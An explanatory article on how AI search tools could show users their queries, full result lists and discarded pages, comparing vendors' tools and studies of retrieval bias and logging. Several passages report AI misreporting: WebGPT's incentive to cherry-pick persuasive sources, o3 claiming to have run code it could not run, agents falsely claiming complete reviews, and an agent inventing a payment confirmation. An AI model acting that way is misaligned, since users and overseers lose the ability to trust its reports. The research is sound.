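# Showing users the searches behind an AI answer: queries, full result lists and re-running as a check on retrieval

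## How does an AI system search, and what could it show of the search?

Language models such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude answer many questions from what they learned in training. For recent or specialised matters, the companies that run them connect the model to a search engine. The model writes queries, receives a batch of web pages, and composes an answer with links to some of them. The user sees the answer and the links, but not the queries, the full list of pages returned, or which pages the model dropped. If the model searched mostly for one side of a question, or kept mostly pages from one side, the answer can mislead even when its links are good. One proposed remedy is to show users the whole search and let them repeat or change it.

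### From the question to the answer

Suppose a user asks whether intermittent fasting (eating only within certain hours or on certain days) helps people with type 2 diabetes. The example and its counts are invented, but commercial systems follow steps like these.

The model first decides whether to search. According to AWS's *Web Search*, the manual for the search tool that Amazon sells to software developers, the model makes this decision itself, based on whether the request needs current information. If it doesn't search, there are no searches to show. In this example, it searches and writes five queries, which might include "intermittent fasting blood sugar randomised trial" and "fasting with insulin risk of low blood sugar". The queries don't have to repeat the user's words.

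The queries go to a search provider, which is the search engine or index that ranks the results. It returns ten results per query, 50 in all, each with a title, a web address and a short extract. Some pages appear under more than one query, so there are only 40 distinct pages. Say 20 of them are favourable to fasting and the other 20 report no benefit or warn of harm. The full result list is everything the provider returned, used or unused.

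The order of that list can change what the model reads. In *Search Shapes Conclusions*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) took 200 questions from systematic reviews, fixed the set of studies available for each, and had two language models search them. They scored every study from −1 to +1 by the direction of its evidence. They then compared listing the supporting studies first with listing the opposing ones first, changing nothing else. The average score of the studies the models read differed by about 0.24 between the two orders. The models were fairly small and searched for only four rounds, so the figure may not carry over to the strongest systems. The effect is still plausible, because a model that starts at the top of the list and stops early reads whatever the provider put there.

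The software may then remove duplicates or blocked sites, and the model skips pages whose title or extract looks unpromising. The model opens 12 of the 40 pages, meaning it fetches their text, and cites 8 of those 12 in its answer. The other 32 are discarded results. The system filtered out or did not open 28 of them, and it opened 4 but did not use them.

In practice, the steps repeat. If the first results are not enough, the model can use what it has found to rewrite a query and search again, as the AWS manual explains.

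Real counts vary a good deal. Sharma and Suchdev (2026), in *How Web Research Agents Interpret User Priorities*, tested two agents (models that run their own searches), one built on an OpenAI model and one on an Anthropic model. Each agent wrote 18 cited comparisons of Microsoft and Alphabet. In *CITECHOICE* (2026), an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 used a tool that returned five results per search to answer 129 questions on everyday topics. The table compares these counts with the invented ones. The real figures are averages per question, except the 12 and the 6 in the last column, which are medians.

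| | Fasting case (invented) | OpenAI agent, companies | Anthropic agent, companies | GPT-5.4 agent, everyday topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queries | 5 | 14 | 11 | 3 |
| Results returned | 50 | 99 | 105 | 13 |
| Distinct pages | 40 | not given | not given | 12 |
| Pages opened | 12 | some, count not given | 0 | page text came with the results |
| Pages cited | 8 | 7 | 35 | 6 |

The Anthropic agent's count is zero because it never used its tool for opening pages and wrote its reports from the search results alone. Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026), in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, found a similar pattern across 65 reports per system. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna opened 19% of the pages it cited, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 opened 2%. Luna worked mostly from extracts with a median length of 585 characters, about a paragraph. The invented system opens every page it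 cites, unlike some real systems.

This also complicates the attribution gap, a figure that critics of these systems like to use. The gap is the number of pages a system consulted minus the number it cited. In the fasting case it is 4 if only opened pages count as consulted, and 32 if pages read as extracts count too. For the Anthropic agent, counting only opened pages gives a negative number. Anyone who publishes an attribution gap therefore needs to define "consulted".

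### How much could the system show?

A search record lists the queries an AI system issued, the results each returned, the pages it opened and the sources it cited. The software that runs the searches can log them as they happen, which produces a tool record. The model can also give its own account of how it searched, but this may differ from what it did. For the fasting question, the tool record would list five queries and 50 results, while the model's own account might be a single sentence about having looked at recent trials on both sides.

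A designer who wants to show something of this has roughly three degrees of openness to choose from.

If the system shows only citations, the user sees eight links. The sample answer in the AWS manual also shows only citations. It pairs each link with the text the link supports, and it lists no queries or unused results.

The whole search record also shows the user the five queries, the 50 results and which 12 pages the model opened. The user can then see the 20 unfavourable pages even if the answer mentions none of them.

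The most open design also lets the user re-run a search, which means sending a query again, unchanged or altered, to see whether the results and the answer change. A counter-query is an altered query that looks for evidence against the answer, such as "intermittent fasting type 2 diabetes no benefit".

Users need this last ability even with a complete record, because the record covers only what the system looked for. If none of the five queries had covered the risks of fasting, a user could read all 50 results and still learn little about them, though a single counter-query might bring them up at once.

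Another limit remains however much is logged. Sharma and Suchdev saved the queries, returned sources and citations from every run, but they still could not tell why an agent had judged the companies by one standard and not another, or how well the sources represented the evidence on the open web.

### What does checking a citation prove?

Suppose the answer is that fasting helps, and all eight cited pages are favourable. A careful user opens each link and finds the passage that the answer relies on. The user now knows that the eight pages contain what they are cited for, but has not checked the other 32.

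*How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026), a study of research agents, keeps these two matters apart with a pair of ratios:

- citation precision = cited documents that support their claims ÷ documents cited
- document utilisation = documents cited ÷ documents retrieved

For the fasting answer, precision is 8/8 and utilisation is 8/40. Low utilisation isn't necessarily a problem, since many search results are repetitive or irrelevant. But neither ratio depends on whether the unused pages support or contradict the answer, which is what the user would want to know.

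Xiao and colleagues define a quantity that does depend on it. They fix a pool of N documents, give each document a score Y between −1 and +1 according to which side it supports, and take the plain average over the pool:

θ* = (Y₁ + Y₂ + … + Y_N) / N

They then compare θ* with the same average taken over only the documents the agent read. If favourable pages count as +1 and unfavourable ones as −1, the 40 pages on fasting average 0. The eight cited pages are all cited correctly, but every one is favourable, so they average +1.

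Steering means searching or selecting so that the answer leans towards a conclusion that a fair search would not support, whether or not anyone intended it. A company could steer on purpose to favour a product. Xiao and colleagues describe how it can also happen unintentionally. An early favourable document leads the model to write similar queries, the model opens more favourable results, and it stops before it reaches the counter-evidence.

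Eight favourable pages out of an evenly divided 40 do not by themselves prove steering. If the 20 favourable pages were randomised trials and the other 20 were copies of one blog post, a fair search would also favour fasting. Xiao and colleagues write that equal weights are a convention of their benchmark, and that the average describes a chosen pool of documents rather than the true answer to the question. The full result list does give the user a reason to ask about the missing pages.

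A citation check can also miss a slant in how an answer uses the cited pages. Singha Roy and colleagues use the word "smoothing" for conclusions that are more decisive than the cited documents warrant. For example, an answer might claim that fasting helps people with diabetes and cite a page that partly supports this, but the page might report only better blood sugar after twelve weeks in patients who took no insulin. To measure smoothing, the researchers had one AI agent search the cited documents for support and another search them for qualifications and counter-evidence. A judging model then scored each claim from 1 (no smoothing) to 5, and the researchers counted scores of 3 or higher as material smoothing. Across seven systems and four sets of questions, at least 22% of the claims reached that level in every combination. The exact share is uncertain, because a human annotator agreed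 with only 62% of the judging model's sampled ratings at that level. A longer list of results would do little to reveal smoothing, because the user would have to read past the supporting sentence in the cited page to find it.

### WebGPT and the sources that persuade

AI researchers began to worry about selected sources with one of the first language models that could browse. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) describes a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 trained to use a simple, text-only browser. At each step the model received a written summary of where it was and issued one command: search with Microsoft's Bing, follow a link, scroll, find a phrase on the page, or quote. Quoting saved the extract with the page's title and domain. When browsing ended, the model received the question and its saved quotes and wrote the answer from them.

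The training started with about 6,000 demonstrations of people answering questions with the same browser. The researchers then showed people pairs of answers, each with its quotes, and collected about 21,500 judgements of which was better. They used these judgements to train a second model, a reward model, to predict which answers people would prefer. The best version of WebGPT wrote 64 answers to each question and kept the one the reward model ranked highest. Raters preferred its answers to those of the human demonstrators 56% of the time.

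The quotes were meant to make the raters' job feasible. Judging whether a claim is true can take expertise, whereas judging whether a quote supports it is much easier, and raters agree on it more often. But the model chose the quotes. The selected answer is the one most likely to convince a rater out of 64 attempts, each of which may have visited different pages, and a one-sided set of quotes can be very convincing.

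Nakano and colleagues write that their procedure for using references to evaluate factual accuracy gives models an incentive to "cherry-pick references that they expect labelers [raters] to find convincing", even where those references do not reflect a fair assessment of the evidence. They report early signs of this in WebGPT, which tended to accept whatever a question took for granted, and they expect the problem to grow with more capable models and more subjective questions.

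The better-known wording comes from OpenAI's post announcing the system: "A sufficiently capable model would cherry-pick sources it expects humans to find convincing". The post describes this mainly as a future danger, though it also mentions early signs, while the paper locates the incentive in the training procedure the researchers were already using. The paper's version is more relevant to someone reading an AI answer today, because training that rewards persuasive references is enough to cause cherry-picking, even if the model has no deliberate strategy.

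Just before the warning, the paper lists transparency as one benefit of the approach, because people can inspect the entire browsing process. The researchers hoped that methods such as debate, rather than inspection, would address cherry-picking. In these methods, developers train models to find evidence both for and against a claim. A user who sends a counter-query does a small part of this by hand.

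### Would showing the search help?

One might expect that showing users the full results would expose steering. The person who asked about fasting would see 20 unfavourable pages in the results and none in the answer, and would question the answer. People say they want this openness. Narayanan Venkit, Laban and colleagues (2025), in *Search Engines in the AI Era*, watched 21 people with technical expertise use three AI answer services and Google. Fifteen complained that they could not see how the service chose its sources, and 19 noticed it picking out one side of what the sources contained.

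The same study also supports the opposite expectation, that users won't read the record. With the AI services, participants hovered over about two sources per question and clicked on about one. One participant said, "I'll just see that there is a source. That's it. I don't verify it." The participants were experts, and the researchers had encouraged them to click on links, so people at home may well check less.

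The services in that study showed only four or five sources on average, so participants had little to explore. On Google, the same participants hovered over about 12 results and clicked on about four, so a long list does not by itself put people off. But they needed Google's list to find an answer, whereas people shown a search record already have one.

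## What do today's systems show, and why not more?

Most people read AI answers in an app, which can display only what its developer receives from the search tool it uses. According to the vendors' manuals, by late 2026 most search tools returned the queries and fewer returned the full result list. Developers could rarely get the page text that the model had read.

The table compares seven tools. It relies on manuals from OpenAI, Google, AWS and Microsoft, on Anthropic's *Web search tool*, and on *Citations*, a manual page from xAI, which makes the Grok models. The entry for the plain search that Perplexity sells alongside its AI answers comes from TanStack, whose software connects other programs to that search.

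| Tool and date of manual | Queries | Full result list | Page text | Discarded results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, newer interface (November 2026) | usually | web addresses, on request | not documented | in the list on request, unlabelled |
| Anthropic (November 2026) | yes | titles, addresses and page dates | encrypted, except short quotations | in the list, unlabelled |
| Google Gemini (October 2026) | yes | no, cited sources only | no | no |
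| xAI (August and October 2026) | yes, with failed attempts | web addresses, by default | possibly, on request | in the list, unlabelled |
| Microsoft, Grounding with Bing (July 2025) | as a link to the Bing search | no | no | no |
| AWS (mid-2026) | not in the sample answer | not in the sample answer | not in the sample answer | not in the sample answer |
| Perplexity, search only (undated) | the developer supplies them | titles, addresses and dates | extracts | in the list, unlabelled |

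### What a developer can put on the screen

Queries are the easiest part to get. OpenAI's tool logs each search. For reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, it also logs each page the model opened and each phrase it looked for within a page. OpenAI says the entry for a search usually contains the queries, but doesn't explain why some entries lack them. An app that lists the queries will therefore sometimes have none to show for a search.

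OpenAI also keeps an older interface, Chat Completions, running for existing apps. It gives developers the cited links but no complete source list. In one developer's tests, reported in *ChatGPT-interpreted vs Raw*, it didn't return the queries either. One app that uses OpenAI's search can therefore show users less about its searches than another only because its developer hasn't updated the code.

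xAI's tool also reports failures. According to xAI's *Tool Usage Details*, the developer receives every search or page visit the model attempted, including attempts to open pages that no longer exist. This could matter in the fasting example. If the model had tried and failed to open a trial report that found harm, the log would explain why the answer never mentioned it.

Companies describe their result lists with different verbs, which can imply different contents. OpenAI describes its source list in one sentence as all the addresses "retrieved" and in the next as those the model "consulted". The user in the fasting example would see all 40 pages if the list covers everything retrieved, but only 12 if it covers just the pages the model opened. xAI lists every source the agent "encountered", which it says includes sources the agent examined and found insufficiently relevant. Anthropic's format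 is the clearest of the three because it puts each query next to its own results, so an app could print the five fasting queries with ten titles under each.

Google's source list is the hardest to interpret. In the Gemini manual, the part of the response reserved for search results holds only the code for a panel of suggested searches, and web addresses appear only as citations. Google's business customers receive a separate list of sources. Google's *GroundingMetadata*, the reference page for that list, first describes it as "the retrieved sources", which could mean every page the model retrieved. It then defines each entry as evidence that supports a claim in the answer. A sample response about the weather in Chicago, in Google's guide for the same customers, fits the narrower definition because the answer relies on both of the listed sources. The list probably leaves out pages that the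 model retrieved but did not use, though one sample is not enough to be sure.

Google has also stopped giving developers a score for how confidently each source supports each claim. Models up to Gemini 2.0 returned this score, which ranged from 0 to 1, but the field is empty from Gemini 2.5 onwards.

Page text is even less available. Anthropic returns it encrypted. The developer sends it back when the conversation continues, and Anthropic's servers decrypt it for the model, but the developer can read only the passages that Claude cites, up to 150 characters each. Microsoft doesn't give developers or end users the raw content that Bing returns. xAI writes on one manual page that developers do not receive the output of its search tools, but another page, *Streaming & Synchronous Requests*, describes a way to request it. xAI updated both pages on 10 October 2026, so the first probably describes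 the default.

A user can often open the original page, but it may have changed since the model read it, and the model may have read only an extract. This makes it harder to check whether the model dropped a qualification, because the user may not know whether the qualification was in the text the model received.

None of the manuals describes a label for discarded results. The developer has to find them by removing the opened and cited pages from the full list. OpenAI's and xAI's logs contain enough for this if their lists are complete, but the logs do not record why the model discarded a page.

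Some results never reach the list because the developer has excluded them in advance. OpenAI lets developers name up to 100 sites to allow or 100 to block. Its sample code for a question about semaglutide, a diabetes drug, allows only five medical and regulatory sites and blocks Reddit, Quora and Wikipedia. That may be sensible, but a user reading the results would not know about it unless the app showed it. The search provider also affects which pages can appear. AWS offers OpenAI's models with Amazon's own web index, so the same model may work from different pages there.

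A developer who wants a complete record can buy search separately. Perplexity's search service takes queries from the developer's program and returns titles, web addresses, extracts and dates, all of which the program can save. Perplexity also sells finished answers. According to AIsa, a reseller, these come with fields for citations and search results, both containing the sources used for the answer. AIsa's description doesn't mention queries.

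### When the model writes its own filter

In February 2026 Anthropic introduced dynamic filtering, which lets Claude discard search results before reading them. Claude writes a small program that runs the searches and sorts through the results, and only the program's output reaches the model. Dynamic filtering is the default in newer versions of the search tool.

Suppose Claude's program for the fasting question keeps only paragraphs that contain "HbA1c", a blood test for average sugar levels. That is a reasonable way to find trial results, but it would also remove a paragraph about patients on insulin who fainted while fasting, unless that paragraph mentioned the test. Claude would then write its answer without having seen the warning.

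By default, the developer still receives the searches and their results, along with the program's output. In a basic search, every listed result goes to Claude, but with filtering the results go to the program, and Claude may read very little of them. An app that labels the list "sources Claude read" would then mislead its users.

Developers can also use a setting in the newest version to remove the filtered searches, both queries and results, from the response once the program has finished. Anthropic offers it for automated work that doesn't need the raw search content. An app that uses the setting has no tool record of those searches to show, so its users would have only the model's own account of them.

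Anthropic has good reason to filter search results, which contain a lot of irrelevant text that can make answers worse. Anthropic's *Increase web search accuracy and efficiency with dynamic filtering* (2026) reports tests of two Claude models with and without the filter. On BrowseComp, where the model must find one deliberately obscure fact, Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 45.3% to 61.6% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 33.3% to 46.6%. On DeepsearchQA, where it must find every correct answer to a question, scores rose by about seven points. The average gain was 11 points, with 24% less input text.

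These are large gains, but both tests have known right answers, so a filter does well if it keeps those answers. The tests don't measure whether a filter keeps evidence on both sides of a disputed question, where deciding which paragraphs are relevant is part of reaching the conclusion.

### Google's display requirement

Google goes further than the other companies by requiring outside developers to show the queries. Whenever an app displays an answer that used Google Search, it must also display Search Suggestions, which are buttons carrying the queries. Under Google's published rules, developers can't change how the buttons look and must keep them visible alongside the answer. Tapping a button must lead straight to Google's results page.

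This lets users re-run a search with one tap. Someone reading the fasting answer could tap "intermittent fasting blood sugar randomised trial" and look through the ordinary results, including trials the answer left out. From the results page, they could also change the query to a counter-query.

However, the page shows the results of a new search, which may not match what the model received. Google lets developers adjust results to the user's location, and the web may have changed since the answer. The user also cannot tell from the page which results the model received or used.

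Microsoft has a similar rule for apps that use Bing. Its *Terms of Use for Grounding with Bing Search* (2025) require developers to show the citations and a link to the Bing results page in exactly the form Microsoft provides. Each company has a commercial reason to insist on its rule, which sends people to its own site, but users benefit too.

Google's rule makes it harder to compare Google with other search engines. Developers may show results from a rival engine, but only separately from Google's answer and suggestions. A design that put the two lists side by side to show differences would probably break the rule.

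### What ordinary users see

GeekWire's *Microsoft Copilot will show the underlying web search terms* reported in 2024 that Microsoft would show users the exact search queries in both the consumer and business versions of Copilot. Microsoft said customers had shown "a strong interest" in seeing them. In Microsoft 365 Copilot, the business version, users can now click a Sources button under the answer to see the exact query and the sources Copilot used.

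Microsoft shows the queries in Copilot Chat but not in the Copilot pane inside Word or PowerPoint, and they stay in the conversation for only 24 hours. Administrators can search and audit the queries through the company's logs, so an employer may be able to examine a query after the employee who prompted it can no longer see it.

In 2025, the general chat apps differed in how much of their searching they showed. ChatGPT had a Sources button that opened a list of links, and its reasoning models named their searches in an expandable summary of their work. Claude's app listed each query with the titles of its results. Perplexity showed its searches as steps and collected the sources in a separate tab. Grok displayed its searches as it worked, which is how users noticed in July 2025 that Grok 4 was looking up Elon Musk's opinions.

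Google showed less in its own products that year. Gemini linked to sources. AI Mode, the conversational version of Google Search, split a question into many searches and ran them at once, normally without listing them, even though Google required other companies' apps to display such queries.

Some scholarly tools show more of their searches. Primo Research Assistant, which searches library collections, turns a question into a query with operators such as AND and OR, and the user can open that query in the ordinary library catalogue. Scopus AI, from the publisher Elsevier, also shows the query it builds for the Scopus database of research papers. Elicit, a tool for reviewing research literature, lets users adjust the search and shows which papers it screened out and why.

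These tools have an easier job than a general chat app. They search databases of papers with known contents, and many of their users already know how to write such queries. Researchers doing a systematic review also have to report their search, so they can use the record for more than checking the tool.

### The reasons for showing less

Contracts are the most concrete obstacle. Under Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2026), developers may show an answer based on Google Search only to the person who asked for it. They may not cache or analyse such answers, collect the links for another purpose such as building an index, or insert other content into the answers or the search suggestions. The ban on inserting content could rule out notes such as "the model opened this page but did not use it". AWS bans bulk copying of its search results. Contracts might also explain Anthropic's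 encryption, though its manual doesn't give a reason.

But these terms mostly restrict copying and reuse, and they leave room to show a user their own search. Google lets apps keep the text of answers in the user's chat history for up to two years, and it lets users save individual answers. Google also writes its own terms, so it could allow more. The contracts hinder outside researchers most. Microsoft forbids developers from using Bing's output to evaluate any AI model, which seems to cover a study of whether a model selects Bing results fairly. Google also forbids developers from tracking whether users click on a particular link or suggestion, so developers cannot measure whether anyone uses the buttons that Google requires them to display.

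Privacy is a more serious objection, because a query can reveal things the user never meant to send to a search engine. Microsoft gives examples from its business version of Copilot. When an employee asks what decision a coworker made about shipping a product, Copilot searches the web for the coworker's name with the words "decision about shipping Contoso product" (Contoso is an invented company). When another employee asks for a summary of a confidential strategy document and a comparison with a rival, Copilot puts the document's main theme in the query.

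Any leak happens when the query goes to Bing. Hiding the query from the employee afterwards doesn't undo the leak, but if the query is shown, the employee can notice it. Microsoft displays queries partly for this purpose. It says Copilot removes user and company identifiers, avoids sending the full prompt unless it is very short, and shows users the exact keywords it sent. The privacy objection is much stronger against publishing search records or sharing them with outsiders. Even a user who forwards a conversation to a colleague might want to remove the queries first.

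Marketers could also exploit exposed queries. If a company selling fasting plans learns that AI systems search for "intermittent fasting blood sugar randomised trial", it can write pages that match those words, hoping the systems will retrieve them. The full result list would also help the company by showing which competing pages the model selected.

Hiding the queries in apps keeps them from ordinary users but offers little protection against this, because a determined marketer can buy them. Any developer can ask Claude a question through Anthropic's search tool and read the queries in the response, for $10 per 1,000 searches plus the cost of the text. Google charges $14 per 1,000 after a free allowance, although its terms ban analysing answers, which would stop a marketer who follows them. The case for withholding large collections of records is stronger, because they would show marketers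 what many people ask and which pages are usually chosen.

The companies might also want to protect trade secrets. A competitor could use enough result lists to imitate a search provider's ranking, or enough queries to train a model to search in the same way. Google forbids developers to reverse-engineer its services or use them to build competing models, and Microsoft forbids them to build a database that competes with Bing's results. But one user's record reveals very little, because it contains a few queries and some public web addresses without the ranking formula or the model's internal workings. xAI already gives developers every address by default, so at least one company considers the risk acceptable.

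The remaining possible reason is clutter. xAI withholds search output by default because it "can be large". The 50 results from the fasting search would fill about 29,000 characters, or roughly 5,000 words, if each extract ran to 585 characters, the median that Singha Roy and colleagues found for one agent. Few people who asked a simple question would want that much text under the answer. But an app can put the list behind a button, as Copilot does, and show only titles until the user asks for more, so clutter doesn't explain why a tool would refuse to supply a record at all.

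### Does the law require it?

Neither the EU nor the UK has a general rule that AI companies must show users the searches behind an answer. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system and to mark AI-generated content, but a company could do both without showing its search queries.

The EU's 2019 regulation on fairness for businesses that use online platforms comes closer, because Article 5 requires search engines to publish the main factors that determine their rankings. But a general description is enough, and users aren't entitled to the results of a particular search. Search engines also don't have to disclose algorithms, or information that would let someone harm consumers by manipulating the results, which already addresses the worry about gaming. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed repealing the regulation. The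 UK kept its own version after leaving the EU.

An individual user might be able to get part of the record through data protection law. In the EU and the UK, people can ask a company for the personal data it holds about them. That could well include queries that a system wrote from their prompts and stored under their account, but it is less likely to include the list of pages that came back. The company also normally has a month to reply, which is little use to someone deciding whether to trust an answer today.

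## Is the record that users see complete and true?

A search record helps users check an answer only if it is accurate and leaves out nothing important. The model might misdescribe its searches, or the company might show users a genuine log with parts missing. Evidence from 2025 and 2026 suggests that models often misreport their own work and that outsiders can rarely tell whether a company's log is complete.

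### Why the software's log is harder to fake

When a model writes a search request, separate software sends the query to the search engine, logs it and returns the results as text, so the log doesn't depend on the model's own account of its searches. If the model runs five searches and later writes that it ran ten, the log will still list five.

Nothing guarantees that the model's own account of its searches matches the log. An app can display both in the same panel, so users may not notice which one they are reading. A line such as "Searched for trials on both sides" could be a log entry or the model's own description of what it did.

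An agent that can run commands on the computer that stores the log might be able to change its entries, so the developer should keep the log somewhere the agent can't reach.

Models can give false accounts of what they have done. In an early example, the research organisation Transluce reported in April 2025 that a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 often claimed to have run Python code, although it had no tool for running code. In one conversation it claimed to have done a calculation on a laptop.

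Later models still do this. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked agents built on 12 models to review sets of files, such as the code of a billing service, and to report how they had done it. A program then checked the tool records and counted a file as covered if even one line unique to that file had reached the agent.

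The agents missed at least one file in 774 of 1,140 runs. In 53% of those incomplete runs, the agent explicitly claimed to have covered everything, and in another 28% it didn't mention the gap. The share of incomplete runs with either problem ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna. The files were small enough for every model to take in at once, so lack of space doesn't explain the omissions. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that covered every file.

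After searching the web to answer a question about fasting, a model may write "I reviewed the recent trials." A user who sees only that sentence can't check it. This is the same kind of claim as saying it read every file it was given, though the model has fewer occasions to make such claims in a web search because the user doesn't supply a fixed set of pages to read.

Users also encounter agents' false accounts of their own actions in ordinary work. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of failures that users reported, counted 679 cases (10.3%) in which an agent misreported its own actions, but only 52 (0.8%) in which it misrepresented the information it cited. These shares don't measure how often agents fail, and they may understate false accounts because users can report only the ones they discover.

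A false account can also lead to real actions. In one test in *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), an agent clicked a Pay button and claimed to see a payment confirmation that was not in the tool output. It then created calendar entries from booking details it had never seen. The log of those entries would be accurate, but only someone who compared them with the earlier output would see that they had no basis.

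### How much did the 2025 logs leave out?

A true log can still be incomplete. *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results* (2025), by Strauss, Yang and colleagues, is the largest study of this question. They were mainly concerned about publishers, who lose visitors and income when AI systems use their pages without linking to them. They analysed 13,929 answers that 11 search models from OpenAI, Google and Perplexity gave in March and April 2025. The answers came from LMArena, where people put a question to two models and compare the results.

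The researchers calculated the attribution gap by treating every distinct page in the search log as a relevant page that the model had consulted. They excluded citations that did not lead to a page or that pointed to pages missing from the log. The log listed no pages for 15.6% of answers, although the models were in search mode, and 30% of answers had no citations.

| | OpenAI GPT-4o | Google Gemini | Perplexity Sonar |
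|---|---|---|---|
| Answers | 5,272 | 2,394 | 6,263 |
| Pages in the log (median) | 2 | 4 | 10 |
| Pages cited (median) | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| Attribution gap (median) | 0 | 4 | 5 |
| Answers with no pages in the log | 24% | 34% | 2% |
| Answers with no citations | 25% | 92% | 11% |

GPT-4o looks best because its logs show it citing nearly everything it read, but Strauss and colleagues doubt that the logs are complete. They infer that OpenAI removed pages the model had used but not cited. As evidence, they point to the 7% of GPT-4o's citations that didn't appear in the log. If the model had visited those pages, the log was incomplete, but they allow that it may have remembered the addresses from training.

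The 7% is weaker evidence than it appears, because it concerns cited pages and the suspicion is about uncited ones. Also, a log copied from the citations would have included every cited page. The close match between log and citations is stronger evidence, because search systems usually retrieve more pages than they use. Sonar's typical log, for example, listed twice as many pages as its answer cited.

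The results may not have been trimmed deliberately. The names of the GPT-4o models in the study suggest that they were the specialised search models that OpenAI offers through Chat Completions, its older interface, which doesn't provide a complete source list. If so, the researchers may have received little more than citations because the interface offered nothing else. Users still could not have seen the discarded results.

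The study shows that a low attribution gap can easily be misleading. A gap of zero can mean that the system cited every page it used, but it can also mean that the system didn't search, as often happened with Gemini, or that the company withheld the uncited pages. A company could therefore improve its score by disclosing less.

Strauss and colleagues acknowledge that the logs may be incomplete. They removed citations they couldn't match to the log, but didn't test whether the rest were accurate or relevant. All 11 models are now out of date, so the figures don't show how today's systems behave.

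### Is OpenAI's source list complete now?

OpenAI now tells developers that its newer interface can return "the complete list of URLs the model consulted". If so, the interface fixes the problem that Strauss and colleagues suspected. No published independent test of the claim seems to exist as of late 2026.

One developer's small set of tests in 2026, reported in *Key Findings for OpenAI Web Search, Raw*, comes closest to answering this question. The developer sent questions to OpenAI's search tool, mostly with a GPT-4o model, and saved the source lists. In three runs comparing the low and high settings for how much search content reaches the model, the list contained 12 sources every time.

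That is far more than the two pages in a typical GPT-4o log from 2025, which fits the idea that the older interface was the problem, although the questions were different. But the higher count doesn't show that the list is complete. The high setting might give the model more text from the same 12 pages, or the list might stop at 12 however many pages the model receives. The developer accepted the list as it was and had nothing to compare it with.

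A proper test would need information from outside the log. Researchers could publish a set of web pages, each containing a different invented fact, wait for the search engine to index them, and then ask questions that call for those facts. If an answer used a fact from a page that wasn't in the source list, the list would be incomplete. If no answer did, the list could still be incomplete, since a model can read a page and use nothing from it. The websites' visitor logs wouldn't reliably show which pages the model had read either, because OpenAI's tool can work from stored copies without visiting the site.

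### Reports that say more than the record

*MiroEval* (2026) instead compares finished reports with the records of the research behind them. MiroMind, which builds its own research systems, gave 13 systems 70 text-only tasks. A judging model extracted the main findings from each record and the main conclusions from each report. It then scored how well the report covered the findings and how well the conclusions could be traced to the record.

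Most findings appeared in the reports, with scores between 59.6 and 87.0 out of 100. Scores for tracing the conclusions back were much lower, from 36.8 for Doubao, the research system of the Chinese company ByteDance, to 63.3 for MiroMind's best system. OpenAI's system scored 59.0, Google's 50.6 and Anthropic's 47.1.

These scores aren't percentages of conclusions. When the researchers replaced the judging model with one from Google, the systems' overall scores rose by 13 to 17 points, although their ranking stayed the same. The exact figures therefore mean little, but the gap between the two directions is more informative because it appeared in all 13 systems when the same model judged them.

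The cause of the gap is unclear. Suppose a report concludes that fasting is safest for people who don't take insulin, and nothing in the record directly supports this. The model may have inferred it from the pages it read, invented it, or found it on a page that the record left out. *MiroEval* doesn't separate these cases and argues that the practical result is the same because nobody can audit the conclusion. That is true for an auditor who has only the record, but the remedies differ because better logging would help only with the missing page.

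The method also works only for systems that reveal their intermediate steps. A company that shows a short summary of the research could get a low score even if its reports were well supported.

### What a detailed log still can't reconstruct

For *Where Scientific Search Agents Fail*, Li and Zhao (2026) ran the search software themselves, which gave them far better access than an app's users have. They gave an agent 540 questions, each with one particular scientific paper as its answer, and logged every search.

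They separated three events that a simpler record might merge. A paper was retrieved if the search engine placed it among its top results, exposed if it appeared in a list the model received, and inspected if the agent tried to search inside it, whether or not the attempt succeeded. They then compared several ways of searching, including one where the agent was told to use the whole question as its query and one where it wrote short keyword queries.

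| Outcome for the 540 questions | Whole question as query | Keyword queries |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 96 | 133 |
| Wrong, paper neither listed nor inspected | 333 | 64 |
| Wrong, paper listed but not inspected | 67 | 277 |
| Wrong, paper inspected | 44 | 66 |

Keyword queries returned the right paper far more often, but the agent usually failed to inspect it. Even when the paper first appeared among the top five results, the agent never inspected it in 83 of 175 cases. Users would be unable to tell the 64 search failures from the 277 selection failures if the record listed only queries and citations.

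The researchers also tried forcing the agent to look inside a listed paper before it searched again or answered. It made 27% more searches inside papers, but the number of questions on which it inspected the right paper rose only from 191 to 199, and it again answered 133 correctly. A long list of opened pages therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the search was better.

These counts come from one set of questions, and the researchers made sure the collection included the right papers. They also ran each method only once per question, so some of the differences could be due to chance.

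Even with this log, Li and Zhao couldn't reconstruct all the text the model had when it answered. The log kept at most the first 1,800 characters of each response to a search inside a paper, and the saved messages lacked some earlier responses. The software also usually condensed older page text into summaries as the search went on. Li and Zhao could show that the agent had received an extract from a paper, but not that the extract was enough to answer the question or that the model still had it when it answered.

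They also couldn't be sure which model they had tested. They requested "gpt-5.6-luna" each time, but the service didn't guarantee that the name referred to the same version throughout.

In the fasting example, an app's label such as "opened" might therefore mean that the software requested the page, that the page loaded, or that the model received its full text. A warning near the end of the page would reach the model only in the last case.

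### What would make a record trustworthy?

Automatic logging is the basic requirement, and the tools for it already exist. Strauss and colleagues point to OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what software does, and to commercial products that can follow a search from the query through ranking to the citation. But these tools don't stop a company from removing entries before showing anyone the log. An entry for a page also doesn't prove that the page influenced the answer.

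Strauss and colleagues also want all companies to use the same format, with agreed names for fields such as the pages retrieved and their relevance scores. Outsiders could then compare companies' ratios of pages used to pages cited. But if companies keep defining "used" differently, a shared format will make their ratios look comparable when they aren't.

Each page also needs a stable identifier, so that a reader can match a search result with an opened page and a citation. The web address could serve, but one page can have many addresses because websites add tracking codes to them. Strauss and colleagues removed everything after the question mark in each address before counting. On some websites that part determines which article appears, so removing it can merge different pages.

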